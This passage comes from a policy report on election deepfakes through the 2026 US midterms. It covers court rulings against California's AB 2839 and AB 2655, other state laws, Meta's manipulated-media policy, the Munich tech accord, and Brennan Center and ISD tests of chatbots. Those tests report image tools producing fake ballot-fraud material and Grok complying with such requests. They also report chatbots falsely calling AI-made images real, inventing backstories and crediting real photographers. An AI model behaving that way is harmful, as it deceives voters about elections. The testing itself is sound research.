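| State asks an appeals court to restore AB 2655 | 12 January 2026 | 535 |
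| Midterm elections | 3 November 2026 | 830 |

### The bills already pending

All three Assembly Bills (ABs) were five months old when Kohls posted the video, so they were not introduced in response to it, although the dates of the laws suggest otherwise. The Assembly numbers bills in order of introduction, so AB 2355 was at least as old as AB 2655, and AB 2839 had to be introduced by the deadline for new bills, two days after AB 2655. The legislature's findings for AB 2839 cited the Biden robocalls in New Hampshire, a more likely influence on the bills than anything in July. California had already passed an election-deepfake law in 2019.

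The video probably sped up the final votes and may have changed the text. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), an account by Kohls's lawyers, states that legislators worked with Newsom's office to remove an exemption for satire from AB 2839 and replaced it with a labelling requirement. The lawyers are not neutral, but the final law did require the label. If their account is right, the video made the law stricter on parody, the kind of speech American courts were most likely to protect.

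*Governor Newsom signs bills to combat deepfake election content* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2024) summarises the three laws. AB 2839 barred people from knowingly distributing deceptive AI-made or manipulated material about candidates, officials and voting, starting 120 days before an election. AB 2655 required large online platforms to remove or label such material when users reported it. AB 2355 requires a disclosure on political advertisements that AI generated or substantially altered, and the state's campaign-finance regulator enforces it.

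Only AB 2839 took effect before the 2024 election, and a judge blocked it 15 days later. Even if AB 2655 had been in effect, it would have been slow to help with a last-minute fake, because it gave platforms 36 hours to answer a report and 72 hours to remove the material. In the invented case from the first section, the candidate's staff complained at 18:00 on Friday. The platform would have had to answer them by 06:00 on Sunday, an hour before polls opened, but it could have left the clip up until Monday evening.

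### AB 2839 and the First Amendment

Kohls's lawyers filed suit minutes after Newsom signed the bills. On 2 October 2024, federal judge John Mendez in Sacramento issued a preliminary injunction against AB 2839, and the state did not appeal. The Babylon Bee, a satirical website, and Kelly Chang Rickert, a lawyer who wanted to share political deepfakes, then joined the case.

Mendez gave his full reasons the following August in the *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025). The First Amendment protects many false statements, as the US Supreme Court held in United States v. Alvarez, a 2012 case about false claims to military honours. Defamation and fraud are exceptions, but they generally require someone to have suffered actual harm. AB 2839 applied to material that was only "reasonably likely" to harm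 a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, and anyone who received it could sue. It also treated opinions unequally, because it punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not ones that helped, such as the TikTok videos of Indonesian candidates speaking fluent Arabic.

The law therefore had to pass strict scrutiny, which requires a state to show that its law serves a compelling interest in the least restrictive way. Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest because political deepfakes put elections at risk, and cited the Biden robocalls. But he found that the state had not shown why narrower measures would fail. It could have limited the law to false statements about when, where and how to vote, or allowed only candidates harmed by a fake to sue. It could also have paid for public education or relied on fact-checking and existing defamation laws.

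The state replied that the law covered only material presented as an authentic record, so it did not cover parody. This was difficult to reconcile with the state's earlier argument that a voter could have believed the Harris video was real. When Mendez asked the state's lawyer whether AB 2839 covered that video, the lawyer took no position, although Newsom had told the public that the video was now illegal. Mendez took the non-answer as a sign that the law was too vague for speakers to know what it prohibited. The labeling requirement did not save the law, because the label had to be so large that it would have filled the screen in many videos, and Mendez wrote that a compulsory disclaimer "would kill the joke".

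The court's confidence in corrections is the least convincing part of its ruling. The state's expert had warned that deepfakes spread too quickly for governments to counter, and the plaintiffs' expert answered that Community Notes and Grok were already working at scale. But Community Notes usually appear after most of a post's audience has seen it, and most chatbots failed the Brennan Center's detection tests. The state's expert was probably right about a fake posted two days before a vote, but that argument supports a ban covering the last few days of a campaign much better than one covering four months.

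The narrower law that Mendez described would cover a message that misleads people about how voting works, such as the Biden robocall, but not a clip like the one in Slovakia, which faked a conversation about bribery and did not misstate any voting procedure. Under such a law, Michal Šimečka would have had to sue for defamation, and the case could hardly have ended before the polls opened.

Eugene Volokh, a law professor who follows free-speech cases, told The Washington Times (2024) the day after the injunction that lower courts had already struck down some bans on campaign lies. He added that "maybe some courts will say it's different when it's a deepfake," though Mendez had not done so.

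The judge's order bars California from enforcing AB 2839 only against Kohls, the Babylon Bee and Rickert, although news reports describe the law as struck down. Anyone else would have to go to court and cite the ruling, and would very likely win before the same judge. California does not appear to have appealed.

### AB 2655 and Section 230

The challenge to AB 2655 succeeded on 5 August 2025, when Mendez ruled that the law conflicted with Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996. He did not decide the free speech question. Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of what its users post, and it overrides conflicting state laws.

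Nobody disputed that X and Rumble were online services or that the posts came from their users, so the case depended on whether AB 2655 treated the companies as publishers. Mendez held that removing a post is a publisher's decision and that adding a label resembles editing. The reporting requirement failed because it supported the removals and labels. It also conflicted with another part of Section 230, which protects companies that give users tools to filter objectionable material. Under AB 2655, a company could be taken to court if the state thought its reporting tool was inadequate.

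According to X's brief, the state argued on appeal that AB 2655 left platforms no editorial choice, so they were not acting as publishers when they obeyed it. The state also argued that platforms did not have to monitor posts, and that any penalty would be for disobeying a statute, not for a publishing decision. X answered that Section 230 forbids taking that choice away from a publisher. If the state's argument about disobedience were right, any state could get around Section 230 by writing its demands into a statute. X's argument is stronger. The state's claim about monitoring is also weak, because the law required platforms to find and remove copies "substantially similar" to a post they had already taken down.

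X's complaint about the workload is less persuasive, because a platform broke the removal rule only if it knew that a reported post met the definition or recklessly ignored the fact. An honest mistake about an obscure official should not have counted as a violation. The law did cover many people, including at least 866 candidates in the 2026 elections and possibly hundreds of thousands of elected officials nationwide, and Mendez accepted that platforms could not know what all of them had or had not said.

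The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) protects X and Rumble. The state then agreed with the remaining plaintiffs not to enforce AB 2655 against any service that Section 230 covers. Because the law applies only to large online platforms, this left the state with almost no one to enforce it against. Legislators had reason to expect this because, as X noted in its brief, the bill's legislative history acknowledged the Section 230 problem.

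In January 2026, California asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to restore the law, as MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* reports. The companies and satirists filed their replies on 11 March, and the court does not appear to have ruled. Even if the state wins, it will have to answer the free-speech objections that Mendez left undecided. No state can currently expect to enforce a takedown deadline like India's three-hour limit. Congress, unlike a state, can impose a deadline without conflicting with an earlier federal statute, and it has already done so for intimate images.

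### How many states passed laws

Five states had laws on election deepfakes when the Biden robocalls went out in January 2024. Texas and California had passed theirs in 2019, and Minnesota, Washington and Michigan in 2023. By October 2026, about 31 states regulated political deepfakes and at least 28 of those required disclosure, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count cited in *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats* (Walker, 2026).

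About 26 states therefore joined in less than three years. The robocalls probably persuaded some of them, as they did New Hampshire, but three states had acted in 2023 without a comparable American incident. The total is also a count of statutes, whether or not a state can enforce them. Judges have looked at only a few, with mixed results:

| Law | Result in court | Position at the 2026 midterms |
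|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 | Unconstitutional, August 2025 | State cannot use it against three plaintiffs |
| California AB 2655 | Conflicts with Section 230, August 2025 | State has agreed not to use it; appeal pending |
| Hawaii Act 191 | Unconstitutional, January 2026 | Effectively blocked |
| Minnesota's 2023 law | Injunction refused, February 2026 | In force |
| Montana SB 25 | Probably unconstitutional, September 2026 | State cannot use it against two plaintiffs |

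Hawaii's Act 191 set criminal and civil penalties for recklessly distributing deceptive media about candidates, unless it carried a disclaimer as large as the largest text in the video. The law applied from the first working day of February in every election year. Judge Shanlyn Park ruled against it on 30 January 2026, the last working day before it would have applied to the midterms. Her reasoning was similar to Mendez's. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026), which quotes the order at length, shows that the state's own expert did little to help its case. The expert agreed that better media literacy would make voters less likely to believe deepfakes, and objected mainly that teaching it would cost more than a ban. Park replied that the First Amendment does not let a state restrict speech for the sake of efficiency.

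Minnesota's ban is harsher in some ways but has survived so far. According to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*, it is a crime to share a deepfake within 90 days of an election or party convention while knowing that it is fake and intending to harm a candidate or influence the result. Kohls and a Republican state legislator, Mary Franson, sued on 27 September 2024. On 9 February 2026, the Eighth Circuit federal appeals court refused to suspend the law while the case continued. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the judges faulted Franson for waiting 16 months after the law passed to ask for an injunction.

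The court did not decide that the ban was constitutional. Kohls had sued within minutes in California and got his injunction in 15 days, so the difference between the two states is partly due to how quickly the opponents sued.

X has also challenged Minnesota's deepfake law, so far without success. *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (internetcases, 2025) explains that in July 2025 a judge put the company's constitutional claims on hold until the Eighth Circuit had dealt with the Kohls case, but let it argue Section 230. That December, Judge Laura Provinzino rejected the Section 230 argument because X had not shown that the law could harm it in a way that gave it standing to sue, according to Weld (2025), in *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law*. Because she ruled on standing, her decision does not conflict with Mendez's reading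 of Section 230. X's case was always going to be harder in Minnesota, because the state's law targets whoever shares a deepfake, while California's AB 2655 imposed duties directly on platforms.

### What federal bodies did

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) decided on 19 September 2024, two days after Newsom's signing ceremony, not to write a new rule on AI. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, had petitioned in 2023 for a rule stating that an existing ban on "fraudulent misrepresentation" covered deepfakes. The commissioners instead issued an interpretation explaining that the ban applies whatever technology a campaign uses. The FCC had taken a similar approach to cloned voices in robocalls seven months earlier.

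The FEC's interpretation leaves a lot out because the ban is narrow. It applies to candidates and people working for them who falsely claim to speak for a rival in a way that damages the rival, and to people who pose as a campaign to raise money. Kohls did neither. The ban probably also doesn't cover attack ads that fabricate an opponent's words but name their real sponsor, which make up much of what campaigns produced in 2026.

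Other federal efforts aimed to weaken state AI laws. The House of Representatives voted in May 2025 to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the provision. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Neither effort appears to have blocked a state law on election deepfakes. The plaintiffs who won in California, Hawaii and Montana were satirists, online platforms, a lawyer, a former legislator and his political committee, and they relied on the First Amendment and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act.

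### AI advertising in the 2026 midterms

The Wesleyan Media Project published its first count of AI-made political ads in May 2026 and found many more as the election approached:

| Count | Ads | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| Published 28 May 2026 | 33 | $19.7 million |
| Published 4 September 2026 | 164 | Just under $80 million |
| Through 11 October 2026 | 220 | $137 million |

The May total was about 1% of spending on all ads in congressional and governors' races by then, which Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) puts at nearly $2 billion. In the five weeks after the September count, the project added 56 ads and $57 million. Some of the added money will have gone to ads it already knew about, but campaigns were clearly willing to spend large sums on AI material.

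These totals are minimums. Researchers found the ads through news reports, AI disclaimers, and images that looked synthetic to them (Wesleyan Media Project, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). That method will miss convincing, unlabeled fakes, which are the most likely to deceive. Many of the ads it did find are not deepfakes, because the project also counts ads that merely used AI to generate or enhance something.

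Most of the ads favoured Republicans. PolitiFact cites a November 2025 study in which campaigns were still wary of generative AI because they feared a bad reaction from the press and public. Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told PolitiFact that the Trump administration's regular use of AI imagery had helped make it normal.

The makers of the best-known examples acted openly. In Texas, the Republican Senate nominee, Ken Paxton, ran hyperrealistic ads that mixed real and inaccurate statements by his opponent, James Talarico. An ad in Louisiana's Republican Senate primary showed a candidate busing undocumented immigrants to polling places. Derrick Van Orden, a Republican congressman from Wisconsin, posted a video on X in August in which an AI version of his opponent, Rebecca Cooke, said she wanted to take advantage of corruption. Unlike in New Hampshire,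 investigators did not need to trace anyone, but the targets still had to find a law that applied.

Cooke's lawyers sent Van Orden a cease-and-desist letter on 30 September. He responded with an AI-made duck in a Democratic Socialists of America T-shirt yelling "cease and desist". In North Carolina, Democratic challenger Jessica Bichler sent a similar letter to her opponent, Republican state senator Michael Lee, although the state has no law against AI in campaign ads.

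In Texas, Vikki Goodwin, the Democratic candidate for lieutenant governor, filed a criminal complaint in September against the incumbent, Dan Patrick. His campaign had run ads showing her at a football game in a shirt reading "taxes" instead of "Texas". The state's 2019 law applies within 30 days of an election. On the usual reading, that period began on 4 October, after she had complained, but Goodwin argues that it should start 30 days before early voting. Patrick's campaign took down the ads and called them "obvious parody". It is unclear whether prosecutors have acted on the complaint.

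Montana's legislature avoided that ambiguity in *SB 25* (2025), which restricts deepfakes within 60 days of "the initiation of voting". But the law led to a dispute over satire. KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court* (2026) describes mailers that Dan Bartel, a former state senator, and his political committee sent to voters, showing three candidates with pride flags and pronoun buttons. Three complaints reached the state's Commissioner of Political Practices, who enforces campaign law. On 20 August, the day before a federal hearing, the commissioner concluded that the mailers were satire and said he would dismiss all three complaints, according to *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026) by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents both Bartel and Kohls.

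The concession did not end the lawsuit. By 17 September a judge had restricted enforcement of the law. Ambarian (2026), in *Judge restricts enforcement of Montana law against AI 'deepfakes' in campaign ads*, expected this to lead to more AI in campaign ads over the following weeks. Lutey (2026), in *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*, reports that the ruling covers Bartel and his committee for this election. The ruling is provisional and came about six weeks before election day.

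Most of the other states rely on disclosure rules, which judges may accept more readily than a ban if the required label is small. It is less certain that labels protect voters. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Axios that deepfake ads can work even on viewers who know they are fake.

No state appears to have fined or convicted anyone over an AI-made ad in the midterms. Minnesota's ban has come closest to being a lasting rule, since it was in force at both the 2024 and 2026 elections, but it is unclear whether prosecutors have ever used it. It is also unclear whether California's AB 2355, which imposes a modest duty to label political ads, has ever been used. Kohls's suit did not challenge AB 2355, which has outlasted the two laws that Newsom's supporters had called urgent and first in the nation.

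## What platforms promised after 2023 and what they kept

No state could enforce a takedown deadline in 2026, so American voters depended mostly on rules that platforms and AI companies had set for themselves. The companies promised many of these rules in late 2023 and 2024 and have since dropped some.

### Meta's rule on manipulated media

Meta wrote its manipulated-media rule in 2020, when realistic AI fakes were rare and the main worry was video. Under the rule, Meta removed a video only if AI had been used to make or alter it, an average viewer would not notice, and the person in it seemed to say words they had never said. Parody was exempt. The rule did not cover audio or photographs, or videos of people doing things they had not done. A fake conversation played over still photographs, like the Slovak clip, was at best a borderline case.

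The case that drew attention to these gaps involved a cheapfake. In October 2022 President Biden voted with his adult granddaughter and, at her direction, put an "I Voted" sticker above her chest. Somebody looped the footage so that he seemed to be touching her inappropriately. Versions of the video went viral in January 2023, and in May a Facebook user posted a seven-second copy with a caption calling Biden a paedophile. Another user reported it as hate speech. According to the Oversight Board's *Altered Video of President Biden* (2024), Meta closed the report automatically, and a human reviewer then rejected an appeal. The user took the case to the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions. The copy had drawn only about 30 views, so the case mattered mainly as a test of the rule.

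On 5 February 2024 the Oversight Board agreed that Meta could leave up the edited video of Biden, since it was made without AI and showed him doing something rather than saying it. But the Board called the rule "incoherent", because most phones can edit video and the results can mislead people just as well as AI can. It recommended that Meta extend the rule to audio, invented actions and every method of editing, and specify which harms it wanted to prevent. It also wanted Meta to label manipulated media that broke no other rule instead of removing it.

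The Board asked Meta to attach each label to the video itself and to every identical copy. Fact-checkers had already rated many posts containing the looped video, but Meta had applied those ratings only to posts where both the video and the caption matched, so copies with a new caption went unlabeled.

Meta accepted all three recommendations on 5 April, 60 days after the decision.

| Event | Date | Months after the video went viral | Months after the Board's decision |
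|---|---|---|---|
| Altered video goes viral | January 2023 | 0 | |
| User posts the copy that reaches the Board | May 2023 | 4 | |
| Board criticises the rule | February 2024 | 13 | 0 |
| Meta accepts the recommendations | April 2024 | 15 | 2 |
| AI labels due to begin | May 2024 | 16 | 3 |
| Removals under the old rule due to end | July 2024 | 18 | 5 |
| US general election | November 2024 | 22 | 9 |

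Meta announced its policy change only two months after the Board's ruling, but it had started work well before then. *Altered Video of President Biden*, Meta's public response to the case, dates the company's review to spring 2023. Meta consulted more than 120 stakeholders in 34 countries and surveyed over 23,000 people, 82% of whom favoured warning labels on AI content that shows people saying things they did not say. The Board's ruling probably made the change broader and may have brought it forward, much as the Biden robocalls sped up an FCC ruling that was already in progress. Meta's announcement came 190 days after the Slovak clip.

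The new policy covers more kinds of fake than the old one but does less about them. Meta would now label a clip like the Slovak one and leave it up, unless it broke another rule. It still removes posts that interfere with voting, so a message like the one in the New Hampshire robocalls could come down. The Board reasonably argued that labels restrict speech less than removal does. But their value to voters depends on Meta noticing the fake, and Meta planned to rely on technical markers that AI tools leave in files and on uploaders disclosing that they used AI. Someone trying to deceive voters will not disclose that and may be able to strip the markers.

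The looped Biden video would probably not get an AI label either, because it contains no AI. Meta promised a more prominent label for altered media that posed a "particularly high risk" of deceiving the public, but kept discretion over when to use it. Meta still counted the Board's recommendation to cover every method of editing as implemented in full, and the Board welcomed the result in *Meta Makes Significant Changes to Manipulated Media Policy*. Meta's network of nearly 100 fact-checking organisations was the more dependable safeguard against media edited without AI. Their ratings put a warning over a post and pushed it down users' feeds.

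By February 2024, TikTok and YouTube required users to disclose when they posted realistic AI-generated content, and Meta required the same of political advertisers, according to WHYY's *Meta will start labeling AI-generated images on Instagram and Facebook* (2024).

### The Munich accord

On 16 February 2024, 26 days after the Biden robocalls, technology companies announced a joint agreement on deceptive AI in elections at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of political and military leaders. OPB's *Tech giants pledge action against deceptive AI in elections* (2024) cited the robocalls and the Slovak clip as earlier examples. The conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* lists 27 signatories, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok, X and ElevenLabs. The list does not include Telegram, where the Slovak clip first appeared, or the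 image generator Midjourney.

The companies made eight commitments. They would develop ways to identify AI content, assess their models for election risks, seek to detect deceptive material on their platforms, and seek to "appropriately address" what they found. They also promised to share good practice with each other, tell the public what they were doing, keep talking to outside experts, and support public education.

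AI Elections Accord's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) describes the agreement as voluntary and sets no deadlines. It calls for a "swift and proportionate" response to incidents but doesn't define "swift" in hours, so nobody could show that a company had been too slow. It covers fakes of candidates and election officials, and false information about how to vote, only if they were made with AI. It excludes research models and models sold mainly to businesses. PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* noted that the companies had not committed to ban or remove deepfakes, and suggested that the vague wording helped persuade so many to sign.

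The commitments ran only "through 2024". A year after the signing, the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) assessed whether the companies had met them, using their replies to a letter from Senator Mark Warner, their progress updates on the accord's website, and their answers to the Center's own questions. About 85% of the companies gave Warner some information, fewer than half sent an update to the website, and 12 answered the Center. Across the three sources, companies addressed about two-thirds of their commitments on average.

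The Brennan Center (2025) also published ratings for each company, taking the best result from the three sources:

| Company | Commitments met | Partly met | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Microsoft | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Amazon | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Anthropic | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| LinkedIn | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| LG AI Research | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| NetApp | 0 | 0 | 8 |

These ratings mostly measure how well companies reported on their commitments. The Brennan Center accepted every company claim without checking it independently. Its methodology, *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), explains that the researchers first rated each source separately. Of the "not met" ratings, 65.5% were for missing reports, and the rest were for reports that did not address the commitment. NetApp, a data storage company, scored zero because it never replied. LG replied all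 three times but gave too little detail to earn any full marks.

In ratings published on 13 February 2025, the Brennan Center gave Meta full marks for dealing with deceptive content, partly because Meta cited its fact-checking network. Five weeks earlier, Meta had announced that it was ending fact-checking in the United States. The rating was fair for 2024, but Meta was already taking apart the system it described by the time it was published.

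The signatories do not appear to have renewed the accord. In February 2025 the Munich conference held a discussion of AI and elections with 25 representatives of companies, governments and civil society. Germany held a parliamentary election that month, less than two months after the commitments expired. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, reported that researchers had already found a Russian-linked network of websites carrying AI-generated disinformation. The journal praised the accord as a start but criticised its lack of concrete benchmarks. The Brennan Center wanted any future accord to include a common fund, paid for by the signatories, for independent audits.

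### What the companies withdrew

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced on 7 January 2025 that the company would end its US fact-checking programme, nine months after Meta had described fact-checkers as part of its new approach to AI fakes. He said they had been too politically biased and had destroyed more trust than they created. Meta replaced them with Community Notes, the system X uses. The announcement applied only to the United States, so it did not determine how Meta would handle the fake videos that appeared in Ireland later that year and in Hungary in 2026.

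Zuckerberg's complaint had some basis, since users could not appeal a fact-checker's rating to the Oversight Board. But bias is a bigger problem in policy disputes than in deciding whether a recording is real, and for a fake released just before a vote, speed matters most. AFP took six hours on the Slovak clip, less than half the median wait for a helpful note on X, and most notes never appear. Volunteers may also find it harder than professionals to establish that a voice is cloned. The change probably slowed corrections for American users in the last days before the midterms, but Meta has not published the figures that would show whether it did.

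The other large platforms had made cuts too, some before the accord. In September 2023, the week of the Slovak election, Elon Musk said X's election integrity team was gone and accused it of undermining elections. X signed the accord less than five months later. When Warner asked what X was doing to detect deceptive AI content, the company replied that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation. The Brennan Center criticised the reply for naming no specific measure.

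In June 2023, YouTube stopped removing false claims about fraud in past US presidential elections. It argued that removing them could restrict political speech without doing much to reduce the risk of violence. The decision did not affect YouTube's disclosure rules for AI content. TikTok laid off several hundred employees in October 2024, many of them moderators in Malaysia, as it moved more of the work to automated systems. It is hard to say whether that weakened its response to election fakes, because automated moderation is faster when it works.

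On 17 August 2026, 78 days before the midterms, 18 members of Congress wrote to Zuckerberg, calling Meta's approach to the election "inadequate", according to Congressman Kevin Mullin's *Lawmakers Raise Concerns Around Social Media Deepfakes, Meta’s Rollback of Election Safeguards* (2026). They objected to the end of fact-checking and to reports that Meta had handed more of its risk reviews to AI systems with less human oversight. Mullin's office gave the example of "Emily Hart", a conservative influencer whom a medical student in India had invented with AI tools. The account gained thousands of subscribers before Instagram removed it for fraud.

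Mullin and his colleagues asked how Meta's staffing and budget for election integrity compared with 2020 and 2024, and how it enforced its rules on AI-made political content outside advertisements. An answer to the first question would have been more useful, because a company can keep a policy while cutting the staff who enforce it. Meta does not appear to have published a reply, and they could not compel one because a letter from individual members is not a subpoena.

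### How chatbots handled false election claims

The companies in Munich had also promised to reduce the amount of deceptive material their own AI tools produced. *Fake Image Factories*, a 2024 report from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), an advocacy group, found that four popular image tools made election disinformation in 41% of tests. Midjourney had pledged to block images of Biden and Trump, but CCDH's *Fake Image Factories II* found that it still produced misleading pictures of them in half of attempts. Greene (2025) cites OpenAI's count of more than 250,000 rejected requests for pictures of the major-party candidates in the month before the 2024 election. That count shows high demand, but without the number of successful requests it does not show how well the block worked.

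The Brennan Center tested AI tools in three ways from February to August 2026. Its researchers first posed as people sympathetic to election conspiracy theories and put false claims to six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They then asked AI tools to produce false election images, video and audio. Finally, they showed this material to chatbots and asked whether it was genuine.

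All of the chatbots disputed every conspiracy theory, even after repeated questioning. Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, told Justin Hendrix that this had surprised him because chatbots tend to agree with whoever is talking to them. But in the same interview, *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, Hendrix (2026) quotes the study's finding that half of all responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation. Some of the broken links led to pages that the federal government had taken down.

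ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), a separate test by a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, reached a similar result. No model affirmed misleading claims more than 4% of the time, although Meta's Muse Spark gave ambiguous or hedging answers to 22% of them and Gemini to 18%. Norden warned that chatbots may do worse with new claims, since they have had years of published rebuttals of the old ones to learn from. A fabricated recording released two days before a vote would not have been rebutted yet.

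The results for images were much worse. Every tool the Brennan Center tested produced convincing false material, such as a person stuffing a drop box with ballots, a forged government memo claiming that millions of voters were ineligible, and an invented raid on a registration event. Norden gave no failure rate in the interview, saying only that each tool had made "at least a decent number" of deceptive items. Grok's replies to the researchers at first included a statement that its rules did not list election disinformation as a disallowed activity. Later replies omitted the statement, but Grok still carried out the requests.

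Most of these pictures show invented people and documents rather than a real politician, so they are closer to fabricated evidence of fraud than to deepfakes in the strict sense. The accord's definition arguably would not have covered some of them. Officials find such fabrications harder to rebut in some ways, because there is no candidate to issue a denial. But Norden said the tools sometimes added real officials and government seals that nobody had asked for. The tests are weaker evidence of whether the same tools would clone a candidate's voice.

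When researchers asked chatbots to identify AI-made material, some chatbots said that images they had generated were real, invented events to explain them, and credited them to real photographers. A voter who checks a suspicious picture this way may become more convinced that it is real.

The California AI Transparency Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, has not yet fixed this. It requires companies to put digital labels in the images they generate and to provide free detection tools. The Brennan Center repeated the recognition test afterwards, and Ahmed (2026) reports in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* that most chatbots were not checking for the labels. Norden attributes this to the law, which does not require one company's label to be readable by another company's tool. C2PA, an industry coalition, does maintain a common standard for signed records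 of where a file came from, and several signatories of the Munich accord had cited their membership in C2PA as evidence that they were keeping their promises.

In October the Brennan Center ran its image tests again on six generators. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, found that only OpenAI had made real safety improvements. Ahmed reports that ChatGPT consistently answered requests about election fraud with cartoons, where in the first round it had occasionally produced realistic fakes. OpenAI had also closed a gap between the faster and slower versions of ChatGPT, which had applied different safeguards. Gemini and Meta AI had become worse. Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its images, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order on voting by mail that it had refused to make in April, though some of the text was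 garbled.

The headline about models being "more willing than ever" overstates those details, in which two products got worse and one got better. Still, the changes at Google and Meta happened within months and just before an election, without any announcement that would have let voters adjust. OpenAI's improvement suggests that the problem is technically solvable.

### What AI companies did before the midterms

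By election day, 3 November 2026, the leading AI companies had opened election war rooms, teams that watch for abuse and respond during a vote. Newton (2026), in *The frontier labs launch election war rooms*, calls this an old playbook. Meta had told Warner in 2024 that it ran such operations centres for major elections. War rooms suit the problem because fakes released in the last 48 hours need staff who can decide quickly. But an AI company can only block its own tools and suspend its own users, so it cannot take down a clip made with its tools once the clip is on Facebook or in a WhatsApp group.

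The companies did catch some operations. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and place almost 100 fabricated news stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Legitimate outlets had already published some of the articles before OpenAI acted. Like the hunt for the Biden robocaller, OpenAI's action identified the source and shut it off.

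Companies have protected people's likenesses unevenly. ElevenLabs, whose software produced the fake Biden voice, told Warner in August 2024 that it blocked users from cloning the voices of active political candidates and could trace any recording back to an account. Blocking is probably the most direct safeguard any company adopted, because it stops the fake before anyone hears it, but it doesn't affect other voice tools. Meta, by contrast, launched a feature in summer 2026 that could make deepfakes of users without their consent, according to Mullin's office, and had to withdraw it shortly afterwards.

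AI companies also need outsiders to tell them about fakes, and this has become harder in the United States. Norden told Hendrix that the federal cybersecurity agency had stopped much of its training for election officials and withdrawn from the arrangements officials and companies used to share information about threats. Many officials no longer trusted the federal government enough to accept its help if it were offered again. After the midterms, *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reported on a meeting of researchers held just before the vote, where Isabel Linzer and Lia Merivaki presented research and called for better coordination between election administrators, AI companies and civil society. A county clerk who hears a cloned voice on the Sunday before an election has no federal office that is sure to pass on a warning, and has to email each company's war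 room and hope that someone reads the message.

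## Ireland, 2025, and Hungary, 2026: European platform law put to use

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) legally requires platforms with more than 45 million active users in the EU to look for risks to elections and reduce them. Ireland's presidential election of October 2025 and Hungary's parliamentary election of April 2026 tested that duty. In Ireland, an unknown author faked a television news bulletin, while in Hungary the governing party and its allies regularly used AI videos in their campaign.

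### What the two laws require

*Are Tech Companies Meeting Obligations to Protect Elections?* (O'Brien and Culloty, 2026) explains that the DSA targets risks arising from a platform's design and operation. The law does not tell platforms which posts to take down. O'Brien and Culloty work for the Irish hub of the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-backed network of researchers and fact-checkers. On their reading, a single deepfake is evidence about a platform's precautions, and leaving it up is not automatically a breach. The European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, recommended election precautions in 2024, such as acting against fake accounts and preventing the impersonation of candidates.

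Much of the practical work during a campaign depends on a voluntary Rapid Response System, run at each election by companies that signed the EU's Code of Conduct on Disinformation. Researchers and fact-checkers can use it to report urgent material. The companies promise to review the reports but do not have to act on them. X has left the code and does not take part in the system.

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, requires people who use AI to make a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial, with a lighter duty for satire and fiction. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In *AI-alapú manipuláció* ("AI-based manipulation"), a study by the Budapest think tank Political Capital, Demény, Krekó and colleagues (2026) point out that the Act does not deal with platforms that spread deepfakes made with other companies' tools, which leaves those platforms to the DSA.

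An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which include systems meant to influence how people vote. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 and August 2028. The amendment may also have delayed parts of Article 50, but this did not affect the Irish or Hungarian elections, which took place before that article was due to apply in August 2026.

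Neither law sets a deadline for removing an election deepfake. The DSA's duty to act "expeditiously" covers illegal content, and a false video about a candidate may be legal. A platform that left one up for a week would probably break the DSA only if the Commission could show that the platform's precautions as a whole were inadequate.

### The fake Connolly bulletin

On 21 October 2025, three days before Ireland's presidential election, a Facebook account called "RTÉ News AI" posted a video that imitated the evening news on RTÉ, the national broadcaster. An AI copy of the newsreader Sharon Ní Bheoláin announced that Catherine Connolly, the clear favourite, had withdrawn. A fake Connolly confirmed this "with great regret". A fake political correspondent then said that Friday's election was cancelled and that Connolly's rival, Heather Humphreys, would become president automatically. The video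 could have kept people from voting, so it resembled the Biden robocalls more than the Slovak clip about vote-buying.

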